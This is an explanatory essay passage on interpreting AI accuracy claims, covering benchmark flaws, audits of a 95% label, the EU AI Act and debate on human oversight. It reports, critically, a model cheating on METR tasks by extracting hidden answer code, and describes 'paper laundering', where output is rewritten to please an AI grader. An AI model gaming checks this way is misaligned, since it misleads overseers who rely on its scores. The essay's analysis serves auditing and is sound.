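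### True figures that answer a different question

The reviewer might also look up a capability score for the underlying model. Three evaluations from 2026 show how such a score could mislead her even if it was measured honestly.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR reached three estimates, depending on how it counted the attempts that involved cheating.

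| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. If a supplier quoted only the last one, the reviewer might conclude that the model could easily write a fault report that takes a person two hours. But METR used software tasks, and a model fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon. The cheating may matter more to her than the time horizon, because a system that looks for ways to pass a check could write a report that satisfies a reviewer without finding the cause of the fault.

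ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how the model scored on unfamiliar games without instructions when tested with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. With the second harness, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the second to show what a model can do with its developer's tools.

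Many people soon overlooked this distinction. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, they compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra's like-for-like score was 62.7%. OpenAI had already reported how much such settings could matter in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The reviewer's company may run the model with different settings again. ARC Prize also warns that its games have fixed rules and goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. A maintenance log with missing pages is an example of that complexity.

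The test behind a score can be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers widely used to compare models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that engineers found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%) of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had failed to solve consistently. Most of the flaws were tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved all the problems except those 82 would score about 84%. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that were likely to be faulty.

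OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Faulty tests lower a model's score and leaked answers raise it, and nobody can tell from the final percentage how much each affected it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken too. The best models had passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If the estimate is right, a model passed at least a tenth of the tasks even though they were broken, in some cases perhaps because the tests were too weak to reject incomplete work.

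### Scores the system gives itself or aims for

The value of a score on a single report depends on who produced it. Suppose an AI system mistakes the date of a repair for the date of a failure and identifies the wrong part as the cause. If the same system rates its confidence at 95%, that rating is probably based on the same mistaken date. The reviewer shouldn't treat it as a second opinion, though it may still be useful if someone has checked how often reports with that rating are right.

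A different model may not be independent either. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers. AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. Two models also gave higher scores on average (7.3 and 6.1) than people did (4.3).

Human reviewers are an imperfect standard. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites an experiment in which two committees reviewed the same 882 conference submissions, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. But if AI graders agree with each other far more than with people, two good AI grades on a fault report are weaker evidence than two independent opinions. A grade can also depend on something other than the work. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* also reports that some AI reviewers rated a paper lower when a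 statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments.

The problem is worse when a system is set up to get a high score. *Stop Automating Peer Review* describes "paper laundering", in which a language model receives a paper and its AI review, then rewrites the paper to raise its score without improving the science. A developer could do the same to fault reports, without meaning any harm, by having the system revise each one until a grading model approves it.

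Choosing among drafts is enough to inflate a score. For example, the drafts of a report might typically differ in quality by five points, and the grading model's marks might typically be off by five points. If the system writes ten drafts and submits the one with the highest mark, that mark will be about 11 points above average, but the draft will be only about five points better than average. Repeated rewriting can widen the gap, since the system may learn which phrases raise the mark. A score calibrated on ordinary reports may therefore be far too high on reports that a system has revised to raise their scores. The developer would have to check the score again on the finished reports, against causes that people had established independently.

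### Auditing a 95% label

The reviewer's company can give her some of the feedback she lacks by reinvestigating a sample of reports. The figures in this example are invented.

A supplier labels its reports 95% accurate. The company draws 100 reports at random, investigates each fault thoroughly, and finds 12 reports wrong. If the label were true, the chance of exactly k wrong reports would be:

chance of k wrong = number of ways to choose k reports from 100 × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100 − k)

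If the label were right, the chance of 12 or more errors would be about 0.4%. So either the company has been very unlucky or the label is wrong for its reports. The audit found 88% accuracy, but the data are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 80% to 93%.

The sample has to be fairly large. A system that was right 95% of the time would have only a 3% chance of making ten or more errors in 100 reports, while an 88% accurate system would make that many in about three-quarters of audits. With only 20 reports, the company would need to find four errors for similarly strong evidence, and an 88% accurate system would make four or more only about a fifth of the time.

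The company and the supplier must also count the same thing. If the 95% refers to individual claims, as in the earlier example of ten-claim reports, about 40 reports in 100 would be expected to contain an error, and finding 12 would be a good result. The auditors should decide in advance whether a wrong date is enough to make a report wrong, or only a wrong cause. They should also reach their own conclusion before reading the AI's. If they tended to accept its answers and missed a third of the wrong reports, the 12 they found would mean that about 18 were wrong.

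Checking only the reports with the lowest confidence scores finds more errors per report checked, but it can miss most of the errors if the high scores are too high. For example, a system might give 200 reports a score of 80% and 800 reports a score of 99%. If those scores were right, the system would be about 95% accurate overall. But if the low scores are right and only 90% of the high-scored reports are correct, 40 low-scored and 80 high-scored reports are wrong.

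| 100 checks | Errors expected from the scores | Errors actually found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Low-scored reports only | 20 | 20 |
| Random reports | 4.8 | 12 |
| 60 low-scored, 40 high-scored | 12.4 | 16 |

If the company checks only low-scored reports, it corrects the most errors, but the number it finds matches the scores, and it never discovers the 80 errors among the high-scored reports. Random checks reveal that the high scores are wrong. The mixed plan also reveals this, and it finds more errors than random checks. If the 99% score were right, four errors in 40 reports with that score would happen less than once in 1,000 audits. To estimate the overall error rate from the mixed plan, the company should weight each group's error rate by its share of all reports: 20% × 12/60 + 80% × 4/40 = 12%.

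Both audits OpenAI describes had this kind of gap. For SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and engineers reviewed only those, judging 249 of them broken. Reviewing a random sample of the other 445 would have shown roughly how many broken tasks the filter had missed. Zouhar and colleagues found that skipping passages the AI thought correct could save up to 24% of the cost and hardly change the ranking of translation systems. That may be fine for ranking systems, where a few missed errors have little effect, but not for someone who has to find the errors.

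### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has rules on stated accuracy and overreliance for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include AI that evaluates students' learning and AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity. An AI that drafts fault reports would fall under the rules only in some uses.

Article 13 requires the developer to supply instructions that state how accurate the system is, by what measure, and which known circumstances could affect its accuracy. The instructions must also help users interpret the output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. The design must let them understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely on an output automatically or too much), and disregard or override the output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy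 and repeats that the instructions must state that level.

These articles don't set a minimum percentage, require a confidence score for each output, or prescribe an experiment to show that overseers catch errors. A developer could declare a figure that was true on its own test cases and warn users about automation bias, and users might still approve most of the AI's wrong reports.

The duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

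### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the public policy scholar Ben Green, examined 41 policies that relied on people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people generally can't do what these policies ask, such as judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and overriding it when it is wrong. He argues that requiring oversight can then do harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm seem safe and shifts the blame for its mistakes to the person who approved them.

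Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review. One of the researchers in the Greek study similarly complains in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

The child-welfare hotline workers, who knew other facts about the family, caught some errors, and the translators caught planted nonsense that was easy to spot. These results show that oversight can work when people have something to check the output against, but they don't justify assuming that it works elsewhere.

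Removing people also has a drawback. If nobody had audited the system in the example, the company would still believe it was 95% accurate. This is a good reason to have people test the system, but not to have them approve every report. It is compatible with Green's proposal, which is also about evidence on how a whole arrangement performs.

Defenders of the EU rules could add that the rules don't rely on Article 14 alone, since the developer must make the system accurate whatever its overseers do. That reduces the burden on overseers, but someone still has to check whether the declared accuracy holds where the system is used. Green's objection applies most strongly to treating a reviewer's signature as a safeguard in itself, and much less to an organisation that measures how many errors its reviewers catch.

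### Practices for the reviewer and her employer

None of the experiments tested how people use scores on long AI reports. This gap matters less for random audits because the case for them relies on arithmetic, provided that auditors can agree on what makes a report wrong. The employer should include some high-scored reports in every audit and leave out ordinary approvals when calculating the system's accuracy, since Schroeder and colleagues showed how much such approvals can inflate that figure.

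The employer should also ask what the supplier counted as correct when calculating a score, which cases and settings it used, and whether the system was revised to raise the score. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra show how much the answers can matter. No one has tested whether reviewers who know the answers make better decisions about individual reports.

The remaining practices depend more on how people behave, and all are untested on long reports. In one, the reviewer writes down the likely cause and how sure she is before she opens the AI's conclusion. Annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) judged texts before seeing a model's labels to protect their own judgement, as did the engineers who checked SWE-Bench Pro. The teachers' and annotators' results suggest that this would work for the reviewer, but earlier trials found that people who answer first may also reject good advice. The practice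 could take an hour per report, so it makes most sense for faults where a mistake would have serious consequences and the reviewer is about as accurate as the system.

When she agrees with the report, she should ask whether her view and the report are based on the same records. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists wrongly treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own. She would learn more from inspecting the part or calling the engineer who replaced it than from another AI grade based on the same log.

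The employer could test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting a few, as Zouhar and colleagues did. The errors should resemble real ones, such as a plausible but wrong cause, and somebody must remove them before anyone acts on the report. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, their approval is weak evidence that a report is right, and the employer should have them spend more time on audits.

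A general reminder that AI makes mistakes is easy to give, but it shouldn't replace any of this. In Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had read a warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of those who hadn't read one. But noticing that a system makes errors is easier than finding the error in a particular report.
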